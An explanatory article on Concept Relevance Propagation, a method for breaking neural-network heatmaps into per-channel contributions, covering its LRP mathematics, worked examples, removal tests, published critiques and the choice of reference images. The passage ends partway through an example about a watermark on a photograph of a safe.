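# Concept Relevance Propagation: explaining a neural network's predictions through the features it has learned

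## Heatmaps, learned features and the question CRP was built to answer

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a trained neural network. The usual explanation of an image classifier's prediction is a heatmap, or attribution map, which colours each pixel of the input by how much it contributed. CRP splits this heatmap into a separate one for each internal channel of the network, to show which learned features contributed to the prediction and where they appear in the image.

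Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced CRP in a June preprint, *From "Where" to "What"*. Nature Machine Intelligence published the journal version in September 2023 (volume 5, pages 1006–1019) as *From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. All seven authors worked at Fraunhofer HHI, the Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. Two of them, Thomas Wiegand and Wojciech Samek, also listed the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) and the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), a national AI centre at TU Berlin. These institutions overlap considerably. When Fraunhofer HHI (2023) announced the publication, Samek headed its AI department, held a chair at TU Berlin and was a BIFOLD fellow.

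### Layers, filters and channels

A neural network transforms its input in a series of steps, or layers. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last outputs one score per class, such as "dog" or "laptop computer". In between, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights but does not assign a meaning to any particular neuron.

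Most layers of a convolutional network consist of filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across the image (or the previous layer's output) and compute one number at each position. The weights stay the same as the filter moves, so a filter that responds to a curved edge does so anywhere in the image. The outputs of one filter over all positions form a grid called a channel, and a layer with *n* filters produces *n* channels. VGG-16, a standard classifier used in many of the CRP experiments, has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, each with 14 by 14 positions for an input of the usual size. Early channels mostly encode edges and textures. Later channels combine the earlier ones and can encode parts of objects or whole objects.

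Since a filter measures the same thing everywhere, Achtibat and colleagues use the channel as their default unit and assume, for simplicity, that each channel encodes one concept. "Concept" here means whatever feature the channel encodes, and a human observer supplies the name, such as "fur". Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that several channels may jointly encode one concept, but later work has kept the assumption, including outside image recognition. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a network that takes DNA sequences as input and again treats every filter as one concept.

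### Two kinds of partial explanation

Researchers in explainable AI commonly sort their methods by scope. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines a local explanation as one that considers a single data sample and the model's behaviour around it. A global explanation looks for trends in the model's overall behaviour.

A heatmap is a local explanation, meaning that it explains a single prediction. Some methods compute heatmaps from gradients, while others cover up parts of the image and measure how the score changes. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), the method on which CRP is based. LRP passes a score backwards through the network to the pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines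 Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to show that a classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag, and when the researchers added one to a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was picking up involuntary cues from the people around him. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how the name passed from animal psychology into machine learning. A Clever Hans feature predicts the label in the training data for an irrelevant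 reason.

The source tag was easy to identify from a heatmap because it sat in a corner with nothing else of interest around it. Once the researchers knew where the classifier's evidence lay, they could see what it was. Heatmaps for bird species are harder to interpret. Achtibat and colleagues show heatmaps for several species, and these tend to mark the same body parts, above all the head. A characteristic beak shape, the colour around the eye and the texture of the feathers would all highlight much the same patch of pixels. A person looking at the heatmap learns that the head mattered but has to guess which of its features did. Samek (2023), in *Concept-Level Explainable AI*, gives another example, a heatmap that could mean that the laughing, the colour of the teeth or their size is relevant.

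Global methods describe what a network has learned in general. The best-known family, feature visualization, shows what a unit has learned through images that make it respond strongly, which researchers either synthesize or pick from a dataset. Someone who sees eight such images, all with stripes, has a fair idea of what the unit encodes. But the images don't show whether that unit contributed to the prediction for a particular photograph, and hundreds of other units in the same layer may have been active at the same time. Other global methods test whether a network is sensitive to a concept that a person has specified in advance. They need labelled examples of that concept, so they are of little use for finding a feature that nobody suspected, such as the source tag.

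### How LRP divides up a prediction

LRP begins after the network has made its prediction. The user picks one output, say the score for "dog", and the algorithm sets the relevance of that output equal to the score and the relevance of all other outputs to zero. It then works back towards the input, layer by layer, and divides the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that fed it:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

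Here *j* is a neuron in the upper layer and *i* a neuron in the layer below. The contribution of *i* to *j* is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, the activation $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ij}$ of the connection. The sum of all contributions to *j* is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$. $R_j$ is the relevance that *j* has already received from above, and $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part of it that goes to *i*. A lower neuron usually feeds many upper ones, so its relevance $R_i$ is the sum of the parts it gets from all of them. Relevance passes unchanged through the non-linear function inside each neuron.

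Suppose that *j* has a relevance of 2 and that three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1 to it, so that $z_j = 4$. Their shares are three quarters, one half and minus one quarter, and they receive 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5. The negative number marks an input that counted against *j*. The three relevances add up to 2 again, and this is no accident of the example. For any *j* the shares $z_{ij}/z_j$ sum to one, because $z_j$ is by definition the sum of the $z_{ij}$. Hence

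$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j \Big( R_j \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \Big) = \sum_j R_j .$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the class score the process started from. Each number in an LRP heatmap is therefore a portion of that score, whereas a plain gradient map shows how the score would change if the pixels changed slightly.

Conservation is a weaker guarantee than it may sound, though. Bach and colleagues warned at the outset that it neither singles out one decomposition nor ensures a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides relevance by the absolute size of each contribution, so that every input gets the same sign as the prediction, including inputs that spoke against it. Applied to the neuron above, that rule and two others also preserve the total:

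| Rule for dividing a relevance of 2 | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | 1.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 2 |
| By absolute size (the counterexample) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Positive contributions only (z⁺ rule) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal shares (flat rule) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |

The last two rows are rules that people use in practice. For their VGG-16 and ResNet models, Achtibat and colleagues apply the flat rule in the first convolutional layer and the z⁺ rule in the other convolutional layers. In the fully connected layers near the output, they use the ε-rule, a variant of the basic rule that adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable but loses a little relevance. They mix rules because the ε-rule alone can give noisy maps in very deep networks. The drawback is that the heatmap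 partly reflects the choice of rules. Under the z⁺ rule, for instance, an input that contributed negatively to a neuron's activation gets no relevance from that neuron.

### Why one heatmap is a sum of many

The formula for $R_i$ adds up what arrives from every neuron above, and the addition is where the information about features disappears. Take any layer in the middle of a network, and suppose that every path from input to output runs through it. LRP is linear in the relevance it distributes, so the relevance of a pixel *i* in image **x** for class *y* is a sum over the channels *c* of that layer:

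$$R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid y) = \sum_c R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid y, c)$$

Each term on the right corresponds to a heatmap containing only the relevance that passed through one channel. The ordinary heatmap is the sum of these. A pixel's relevance of 5 might come entirely from one channel, or it might combine 9 from one channel with −4 from another, and we can't tell which from the total. On the bird's head, channels for beak shape and feather colour would mark nearly the same pixels.

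LRP users already avoid a similar problem at the output by choosing one class score and setting the others to zero before propagating. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier for handwritten digits. Propagating all ten class scores at once superimposes ten heatmaps, so the sign of a pixel's relevance no longer means support for or evidence against any particular digit. CRP applies the same step inside the network, where it blocks the relevance of all channels except the chosen ones.

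CRP can explain a prediction through learned features with little extra computation because LRP already computes a relevance for every hidden neuron as it propagates relevance back to the pixels. Researchers had mostly treated these intermediate scores as a by-product. Knowing that channel 361 received a large share of the relevance doesn't help someone who doesn't know what channel 361 encodes.

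### "Where", "what" and "glocal"

Because of that difficulty, the method has two parts. The first shows where in the input the evidence was. An ordinary LRP heatmap does this for the prediction as a whole, and CRP's conditional heatmaps do it for one channel at a time. The second part shows what the network recognised there, using reference examples, which are images from a dataset that show what a channel encodes. A companion technique, relevance maximization, selects the images for which the channel contributed most to a prediction. According to Fraunhofer HHI, the user collects these examples once, in advance, while the heatmaps are specific to the prediction being studied.

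Achtibat and colleagues call the combination "glocal", from "global" and "local". A glocal explanation first identifies the channels that were relevant to a particular prediction (local), then shows what those channels encode in general (global). Their opening example is a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. It put three people in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60 or over, and the ordinary heatmaps for all three highlight the region of the eyes. The reference examples for the relevant channels suggest different evidence in each case: large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for the oldest. These descriptions are still a human reading of sets of pictures, so some guesswork remains, but the pictures provide much more evidence than a heatmap alone. A sensible-looking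 explanation also does not imply that the model is reliable, and the network that the team trained for age estimation got 51.0% of its test images right.

Other researchers had combined the two perspectives before, but their methods were usually less general. One approach combines a gradient-based attribution method with concept vectors and needs labelled examples of each concept. StylEx requires the user to train a separate image generator, with the classifier built into the generator's training. ProtoPNet builds its prototypes into a special architecture, so it cannot explain an ordinary network that is already trained. CRP can explain such networks without modifying them and requires no concept labels. It needs access to the weights and activations, and propagation rules that suit the architecture.

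## Concept-conditional relevance: tracing a prediction through chosen channels

CRP blocks the relevance of unselected channels only during the backward pass of LRP, so the prediction stays as it was.

### The formula and the condition set

The user's choices form a condition set θ, the list of outputs and channels through which relevance may flow. Achtibat and colleagues write it layer by layer. For example, θ = {*L*: {dog}, *l*: {fur}} selects the output "dog" in the last layer *L* and, in some lower layer *l*, the channel that encodes "fur". If $\theta_l$ is the part of the list that applies to layer *l*, then neuron *j* in that layer gives neuron *i* in the layer below

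$$R^{(l-1,l)}_{i \leftarrow j}(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc} \cdot R^{l}_{j}(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta)$$

The fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ is the LRP share from the previous section, and $R^l_j(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta)$ is the relevance that reached *j* under the conditions already imposed in higher layers. $\delta_{jc}$ equals 1 if *j* and *c* are the same unit and 0 otherwise, so the sum acts as a mask that is 1 if *j* is on the list and 0 if it isn't. In a layer without conditions, the mask is 1 for every neuron. In a convolutional layer, the conditions apply only to the channel index, so selecting a channel lets relevance through it at all image positions.

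Conditions within one layer combine like a logical OR. Relevance continues toward the input if it passes through any of the listed channels, and because LRP is linear, the heatmap for two channels is the sum of their separate heatmaps. Conditions in different layers combine like a logical AND. If the conditions are "dog" and "fur", only the part of the "dog" score that runs through the "fur" channel reaches the pixels. The conditions only select routes through the network, so a heatmap for "dog AND fur" doesn't show whether the network would still have predicted "dog" without the fur.

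### A network small enough to follow by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2) = 2, \qquad y = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 = 4$$

ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, changes nothing here. $h_1$ contributed 3 of the output of 4 and $h_2$ contributed 1, so their relevances are 3 and 1. In the layer below, $x_1$ supplied two thirds of the input to $h_1$ and $x_2$ supplied one third, so $x_1$ receives 2 of the relevance of $h_1$ and $x_2$ receives 1. All of the relevance of $h_2$ goes to $x_2$.

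| Backward pass | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, both hidden units open | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| CRP through $h_1$ only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CRP through $h_2$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

LRP gives the two inputs equal scores. The conditional scores show that $x_1$ acted through one hidden unit and $x_2$ through both. The totals in the last column are the hidden units' relevances, so $h_1$ accounts for 75% of the output and $h_2$ for 25%.

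### From channel scores to a concept atlas

When a layer has 512 channels, a user seldom knows which ones to choose, so Achtibat and colleagues automate the selection. They run one ordinary LRP pass for the predicted class, sum each channel's relevance over all positions in the layer, and rank the channels by their totals. They then use CRP to compute conditional heatmaps for the top few. They leave the choice of layer to the user, but suggest starting near the output, where channels tend to be more specialised.

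As in the toy network, the sum of a conditional heatmap gives the channel's contribution to the prediction. Restricting the sum to a region $\mathcal{I}$ of the image gives its contribution there:

$$R_{\mathcal{I}}(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta)$$

These sums can show that a channel has more relevance than the heatmap's colours suggest. In one photograph of a dog, the ordinary heatmap is brightest around the eye, but the "fur" channel has a larger total than the "eye" channel because its relevance is spread over much of the animal instead of a few pixels. Regional sums can also reveal channels that a ranking for the whole image misses. In a picture that VGG-16 classified as "tabby cat", a little relevance lay on some flowers at the bottom edge. The top channels in that region were one for flowerpots, with 6.1% of the relevance there, and one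 for pasture, with 5.4%. Shares tend to be small for whole images too. The top channel for this picture, which encodes cat-like features, had 5.8% of the total.

A concept atlas shows which channels are most relevant in each part of an image. An algorithm first divides the image into superpixels, small patches of similar colour. Within each patch, CRP sums each channel's relevance separately, and the atlas fills the patch with the colour of the channel with the highest sum. Dots in another colour mark the channel with the second-highest sum. Because even patches with little relevance are coloured this way, Achtibat and colleagues can also blank out those whose relevance per pixel is below a tenth of the maximum.

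The main example is a Northern Flicker, an American woodpecker, which a ResNet34 trained on bird species identified correctly. The ordinary heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. CRP finds the five most relevant channels in a middle layer, which the team named from each channel's reference examples: two for dots, one for a red spot, one for black eyes and one for stripes. The atlas places the red spot and the eyes on the head and the dots on the upper body. The dotted plumage is the most relevant feature, which would be hard to guess from the ordinary heatmap. In the tail, where the feathers have a streak of red, the "red spot" channel ranks second.

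Another atlas covers a photograph of a man standing in water, which VGG-16 labelled "swimming trunks". The five leading channels encode the upper body, skin, hair and water, but none encodes the trunks.

Achtibat and colleagues timed their software on a VGG-16 with all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On a Titan RTX graphics card, finding the reference examples for all 13 convolutional layers took 21 minutes, and cropping and masking them took another 28. On an older GTX 1080 Ti, the two steps took 27 and 50 minutes. Once the reference examples exist, explaining a new image through its most relevant channels takes less than a second, and computing conditional heatmaps for all 512 channels of a layer, enough for a complete atlas, takes 8 to 12 seconds.

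### Channels that respond alike and count differently

If two channels respond to the same things, it is tempting to treat them as duplicates. Achtibat and colleagues looked for such groups in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. For each pair of channels, they took the reference examples of both and measured how similar the two activation maps were on those images (by cosine similarity, averaged over the images). One cluster contained several channels whose reference examples show buttons, keys and dials, and the team picked four of these for a closer look. On a picture of a remote control and on one of a laptop, the four activation maps are partly similar. The conditional heatmaps are not:

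| Channel | Reference examples | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None | Weakly negative to none |

Channel 446 is highly relevant for a different class, "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four channels into a single "button" concept would have hidden a distinction that helps separate the classes. Unlike activation, relevance also shows whether a channel counts for or against a class. The activation of channel 357 depends only on the image and the layers below it, while the sign of its relevance depends on the weights above it, which connect keyboard layouts positively to one class and negatively to the other. This interpretation is based on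 selected images, and a stricter test would change the channels and measure the effect on the output.

### Removing channels

Achtibat and colleagues ran such a test on a VGG-16 with 250 random ImageNet images, using only predictions to which the network assigned a probability above 50%. For each image, they ranked the channels of a layer by relevance, set them to zero one after another and recorded how much of the original confidence remained.

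In the last convolutional layer (features.28 in the software's numbering), relevance is concentrated in a few channels. On average, 58 of the 512 channels carry 85% of the cumulative relevance, 74 carry 90% and 100 carry 95%. About 300 play no part in a typical prediction. Zeroing just the top 14 channels cut confidence by 85%, and zeroing the top 20 cut it by 95%. Zeroing from the bottom of the ranking instead did not bring confidence below 15% of its original value until only four channels were left. Channels at the bottom often have negative relevance, so removing them can raise the score. In earlier layers, zeroing the top channels reduced confidence more slowly, probably because many classes share simple features such as edges.

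A similar test on a ResNet compared whole layers. Skip connections in a ResNet let signals bypass a layer, and relevance scores indicate how much of the signal bypassed it. One layer carried more than half of the relevance on average and another less than 1%. Zeroing every channel in the low-relevance layer left mean confidence above 80%, whereas removing channels from the other layer had a large effect.

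This is good evidence that the ranking separates channels that matter from channels that don't. It doesn't show that relevance ranks them better than a simpler measure would, because the published curves compare only the two ends of the relevance ranking and include no random order or ranking by activation. Zeroing channels also has limits. Removing a layer's 20 strongest contributors puts it in a state that never occurred in training, which may account for some of the lost confidence. If two channels can substitute for each other, removing either one may change little even though the network uses both. A fall in confidence also doesn't show whether "fur" was the right name for the channel.

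### Does conserved relevance measure use?

Achtibat and colleagues argue that conservation makes a channel's relevance correspond to its impact on the prediction. In the toy network this holds exactly. Removing $h_1$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $h_2$ lowers it by 1, the same numbers as their relevances. But it holds because the output is a plain weighted sum of the hidden units. Suppose the output unit also has a threshold:

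$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 - 3) = 1$$

If the constant −3 receives no relevance, LRP divides the output of 1 in the same ratio as before, giving 0.75 to $h_1$ and 0.25 to $h_2$, so the total is conserved. But removing either unit now reduces the output to zero, so by that measure each is responsible for all of it. Both results are correct, because LRP divides up a score while removal shows the effect of an intervention. The VGG-16 figures show the same difference. The top 20 channels hold less than 85% of the relevance, but zeroing them removes 95% of the confidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among features, lists causal misinterpretation among the standard mistakes and attributes it to using these methods for causal questions they do not answer.

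The shares also depend on the propagation rule, and the rule that CRP uses in most convolutional layers has attracted a serious objection.

### The objection that later layers drop out

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checking whether the heatmap changes. If it doesn't, it can hardly explain what the trained network did. The paper reported that guided backpropagation failed this test. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that many more methods fail, including LRP with the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions.

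Their explanation is mathematical. Each layer's step in the backward pass is a multiplication by a matrix, and under the z⁺ rule these matrices have no negative entries. A long product of such matrices converges, under mild conditions, to a matrix of rank one, $C = \mathbf{c}\boldsymbol{\gamma}^{\top}$. For any vector **v** of relevances that enters at the top,

$$C\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{c}\,(\boldsymbol{\gamma}^{\top}\mathbf{v})$$

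The expression in brackets is a single number, so what comes in from above changes only the strength of the pattern **c**, and rescaling the heatmap for display removes that difference. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ heatmaps of a VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

CRP combines the z⁺ rule with an ε-rule in the fully connected layers. The ε-rule is close to the basic LRP rule, which does not converge in this way. Sixt and colleagues tested nearly the same combination. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights did change the heatmaps, but mostly in local brightness. The upper layers could make a region stronger or weaker but could not bring out different details within it. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination did not solve the problem.

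This objection affects some parts of a CRP explanation more than others. In VGG-16, relevance reaches the last convolutional layer through only fully connected layers and pooling, so the objection doesn't apply to the channel rankings there, including the signs of the button channels and the removal test. It does apply to the conditional heatmaps, because their relevance continues through a dozen convolutional layers to the pixels. If the convergence is strong, the heatmaps of two channels can still mark different regions, but the fine detail inside a region would reveal little about either channel. The objection affects the Northern Flicker example more, because its channels are in the middle of a ResNet and even their scores have passed through many z⁺ layers. Sixt and colleagues wrote before CRP existed, so this is an extension of their argument, not something they measured.

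Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defended LRP by criticising the test. Binder is one of LRP's inventors, and two of the co-authors, Samek and Lapuschkin, also developed CRP. They make three points:

- The test rewards noise. It scores a method by how dissimilar its heatmaps are before and after randomization, and two maps of random dots are as dissimilar as one could wish.
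- Randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both times. Strong activations also tend to go on contributing strongly under random weights.
- In a ResNet, skip connections can carry the signal past a randomized layer. When the team randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed similar, so the heatmap should too.

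They also compared methods by occlusion. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the regions that each method scored highest with blurred patches and measured how far the prediction fell. Several LRP variants clearly beat three gradient-based methods that do better under randomization.

The reply is a successful argument against using the randomization test to rank methods. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect, and they concede that occlusion is also imperfect because blurred patches make images unnatural. But neither the matrix argument nor the picture of the cat and the dog depends on the randomization test. The occlusion result is also weaker support than it looks. Guided backpropagation did well on it too, and earlier theoretical work cited by Sixt and colleagues indicates that this method tends to reconstruct the input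 instead of explaining the decision. A heatmap can highlight the important object in a picture with one main object and still be poor at distinguishing between classes.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such heatmaps represent the input information that went into a decision, not a score for each input. This more modest reading seems safer for CRP's pixel maps.

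### Scoring internal units on firmer ground

A different objection, from Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, is that CRP is defined as a procedure (propagate, mask, stop) without specifying which quantity it computes or guaranteeing that scores from different layers are comparable. They start from walks, which are paths that visit one neuron per layer. Each walk has a relevance, these relevances sum to 1, and the relevance of a set of neurons is the sum over the walks that pass through it. The toy network has three walks with non-zero relevance: $x_1$–$h_1$–$y$ with 0.5, and $x_2$–$h_1$–$y$ and $x_2$–$h_2$–$y$ with 0.25 each. In these terms, a CRP heatmap is a joint relevance of pixel, channel and output, much like a joint probability, which gives the AND of the condition set a precise meaning. Comparability is less of a problem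 for CRP in practice, since by their own account most common LRP rules are already approximately normalized.

They also compared relevance with the effects of removing channels. For pairs of channels in two layers of VGG-16, they removed each channel alone and then both, and calculated how much of the output depended on the two together. Over 100 ImageNet images, this quantity had a correlation of 0.53 with the pair's joint relevance, computed with the same propagation rules as CRP. Its correlation with the sum of the channels' separate LRP scores was practically zero, but that is an easy baseline to beat, because two channels can both be relevant without interacting. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation with joint relevance was 0.95. Relevance therefore matched the effects of removing channels closely in a simple network, but only moderately in one of the size that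 CRP is meant for.

All these scores concern one input at a time, and a unit may look relevant by chance. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (October 2026) addresses this problem in a network that predicts how active DNA sequences are in different cell types of the zebrafish embryo. The method clusters units with similar scores and tests whether a cluster's CRP scores carry information about the measured activity beyond what the rest of the layer provides. It works from large clusters down to single units and limits the probability of any false finding across the whole search. The selected units corresponded to known motifs, short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins recognise, and these motifs matched the cell types in which earlier studies had reported them active. The tests establish a statistical association across many sequences,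 but they don't switch any unit off.

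## Relevance maximization, feature visualization and the test with human readers

The images that show what a channel encodes can be synthetic or real, and using real ones requires a rule for choosing them.

### Synthetic or real images

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues, became the standard reference for synthetic examples. The method starts from random noise, works out how each pixel affects the activation of the chosen unit, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In symbols, it searches for

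$$\mathbf{x}^\star = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}} z(\mathbf{x})$$

where $z(\mathbf{x})$ is the unit's activation and $\mathcal{X}$ contains every possible image, including many that no camera would ever produce. Left alone, the search tends to end in noisy patterns that excite the unit and resemble nothing. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as a penalty on fine-grained noise. The results look better, but part of what a viewer sees then comes from the constraints.

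*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well synthetic images and photographs help people predict what activates a channel. Participants saw the images that activated a channel most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs (guessing would give 50%). When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay people.

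The researchers deliberately made the task easy by taking the two new photographs from the extremes of the activation range. The example photographs also came from the same dataset, so participants may sometimes have matched objects instead of features. This matters less for CRP than it might, because its users also have to relate a set of examples to a photograph. Achtibat and colleagues cite the study as a reason for working with real images.

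Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the synthetic images produced by feature visualization reveal anything about how a network processes photographs. They first built networks for which these images are misleading. In one, a small added circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. A unit in this network responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. Rewiring the network's whole last layer in this way lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

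The team also tested an ordinary network, since few people will encounter a sabotaged one. They fed it the synthetic image for each class and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, a synthetic image of a cat was only about as similar to cat photographs as photographs of unrelated things are. The similarity rose only in the last third.

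They also proved a limit on how well someone can predict a unit's activation for a new input from its highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other method using the same information guarantees a smaller error, because another network can share both extremes and behave quite differently elsewhere. The theorem is about extremes over all possible images, but real examples have a similar weakness, since the top eight photographs from a set of 50,000 don't determine how the channel responds to the rest.

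Synthetic images have since become far more realistic. *DEXTER* (2025) generates them with a diffusion model, and they score 0.94 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.37 for a method from 2015. But a realistic image can still misrepresent the unit. *DEXTER* searches for a text prompt that makes the diffusion model produce images that strongly activate the unit, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that such prompts lose information. The loss is mild for output classes, which already have names, but severe for internal units, which CRP has to explain.

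A higher activation does not necessarily make an image easier to read. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualization to a model of brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of tissue images, advises against treating generated images as faithful reconstructions of how a model makes decisions.

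### Ranking by activation or by relevance

With real images, the search runs over a finite dataset $\mathcal{X}_d$ instead of all possible images. Activation maximization (ActMax) gives every image a score based on the channel's activations $z_i$, where *i* runs over the positions in the channel. The score can be the sum over all positions or the highest single value:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i z_i(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{act}}_{\max}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_i z_i(\mathbf{x})$$

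Relevance maximization (RelMax) replaces the activations with the relevances from a CRP backward pass:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta), \qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\max}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_i R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta)$$

Both methods then sort the dataset by score, from highest to lowest, and keep the first *k* images:

$$\mathcal{X}^\star = \{\mathbf{x}^\star_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}^\star_n\} = \operatorname*{argsort}^{\text{desc}}_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}_d} \mathcal{T}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathcal{X}^\star_k = \{\mathbf{x}^\star_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}^\star_k\}$$

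Achtibat and colleagues usually show eight images for a channel. They crop each image to the receptive field of the channel's strongest position, meaning the part of the image that can affect the channel's value there, and mask it with a conditional heatmap.

A small calculation shows how the two rankings can disagree. Take a unit $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and look for the sample that best represents $x_1$:

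| Sample | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | Relevance of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

ActMax picks A, because 5 is more than 3. But in A the difference is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, and an output of zero has no relevance to pass on. In B the contributions are 3 and −1, which add up to 2. If *y* has a relevance of 2, the basic LRP rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of (3/2) × 2 = 3 and $x_2$ −1, so RelMax picks B. Under the z⁺ rule, which CRP uses in most convolutional layers, $x_1$ would get 2 and $x_2$ nothing, and RelMax would still pick B.

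In sample A of the same example, $x_2$ keeps *y* inactive; without $x_2$, *y* would be 5. Yet $x_2$ also has a relevance of zero there. RelMax can therefore miss images in which a unit's main effect was to switch another unit off.

In a real network, a channel feeds many units, so the two rankings are related but differ considerably. For one strongly activating neuron in a ResNet, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.547 between activation and relevance across images. Across the neurons of one channel, the correlation between average activation and average relevance was only 0.111.

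The first-layer filters of the paper's bird classifier act directly on red, green and blue, so their weights offer a rare check on the examples. ActMax returns green images for both channel 38 and channel 55, while RelMax returns yellow ones for channel 55. The weights show that both filters favour green, but channel 38 also suppresses red, while channel 55 suppresses blue. Yellow light is red plus green, so channel 55 responds to yellow almost as strongly as to green, and channel 38 doesn't. Both sets of examples for channel 55 are correct, because green excites the channel and the network uses it for yellow feathers in pictures of birds.

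Deeper in a VGG-16, one channel responds both to cars and to coarse patterns. An image of an ambulance activated it most, but the channel ranked only 27th in relevance for that prediction, with 0.8% of the total. For the top RelMax image, an alligator, the channel ranked second with 5.1%.

RelMax also lets the user choose the class whose score the relevance explains. The general examples for channel 457 of a VGG-16 suggest the colour red. Class-specific examples for the three classes that rely on the channel most show strawberries, the stripes on ambulances and the red parts of hens' heads. ActMax can approximate this only if someone first sorts the images by label, and even then a strong activation may have lowered the class score.

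### The watermark on the safe

The choice of ranking made a practical difference in one ImageNet example. A VGG-16 recognised a photograph of a safe, but the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the picture had a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues summed each channel's relevance inside that band and identified the six most relevant channels, including channel 361.

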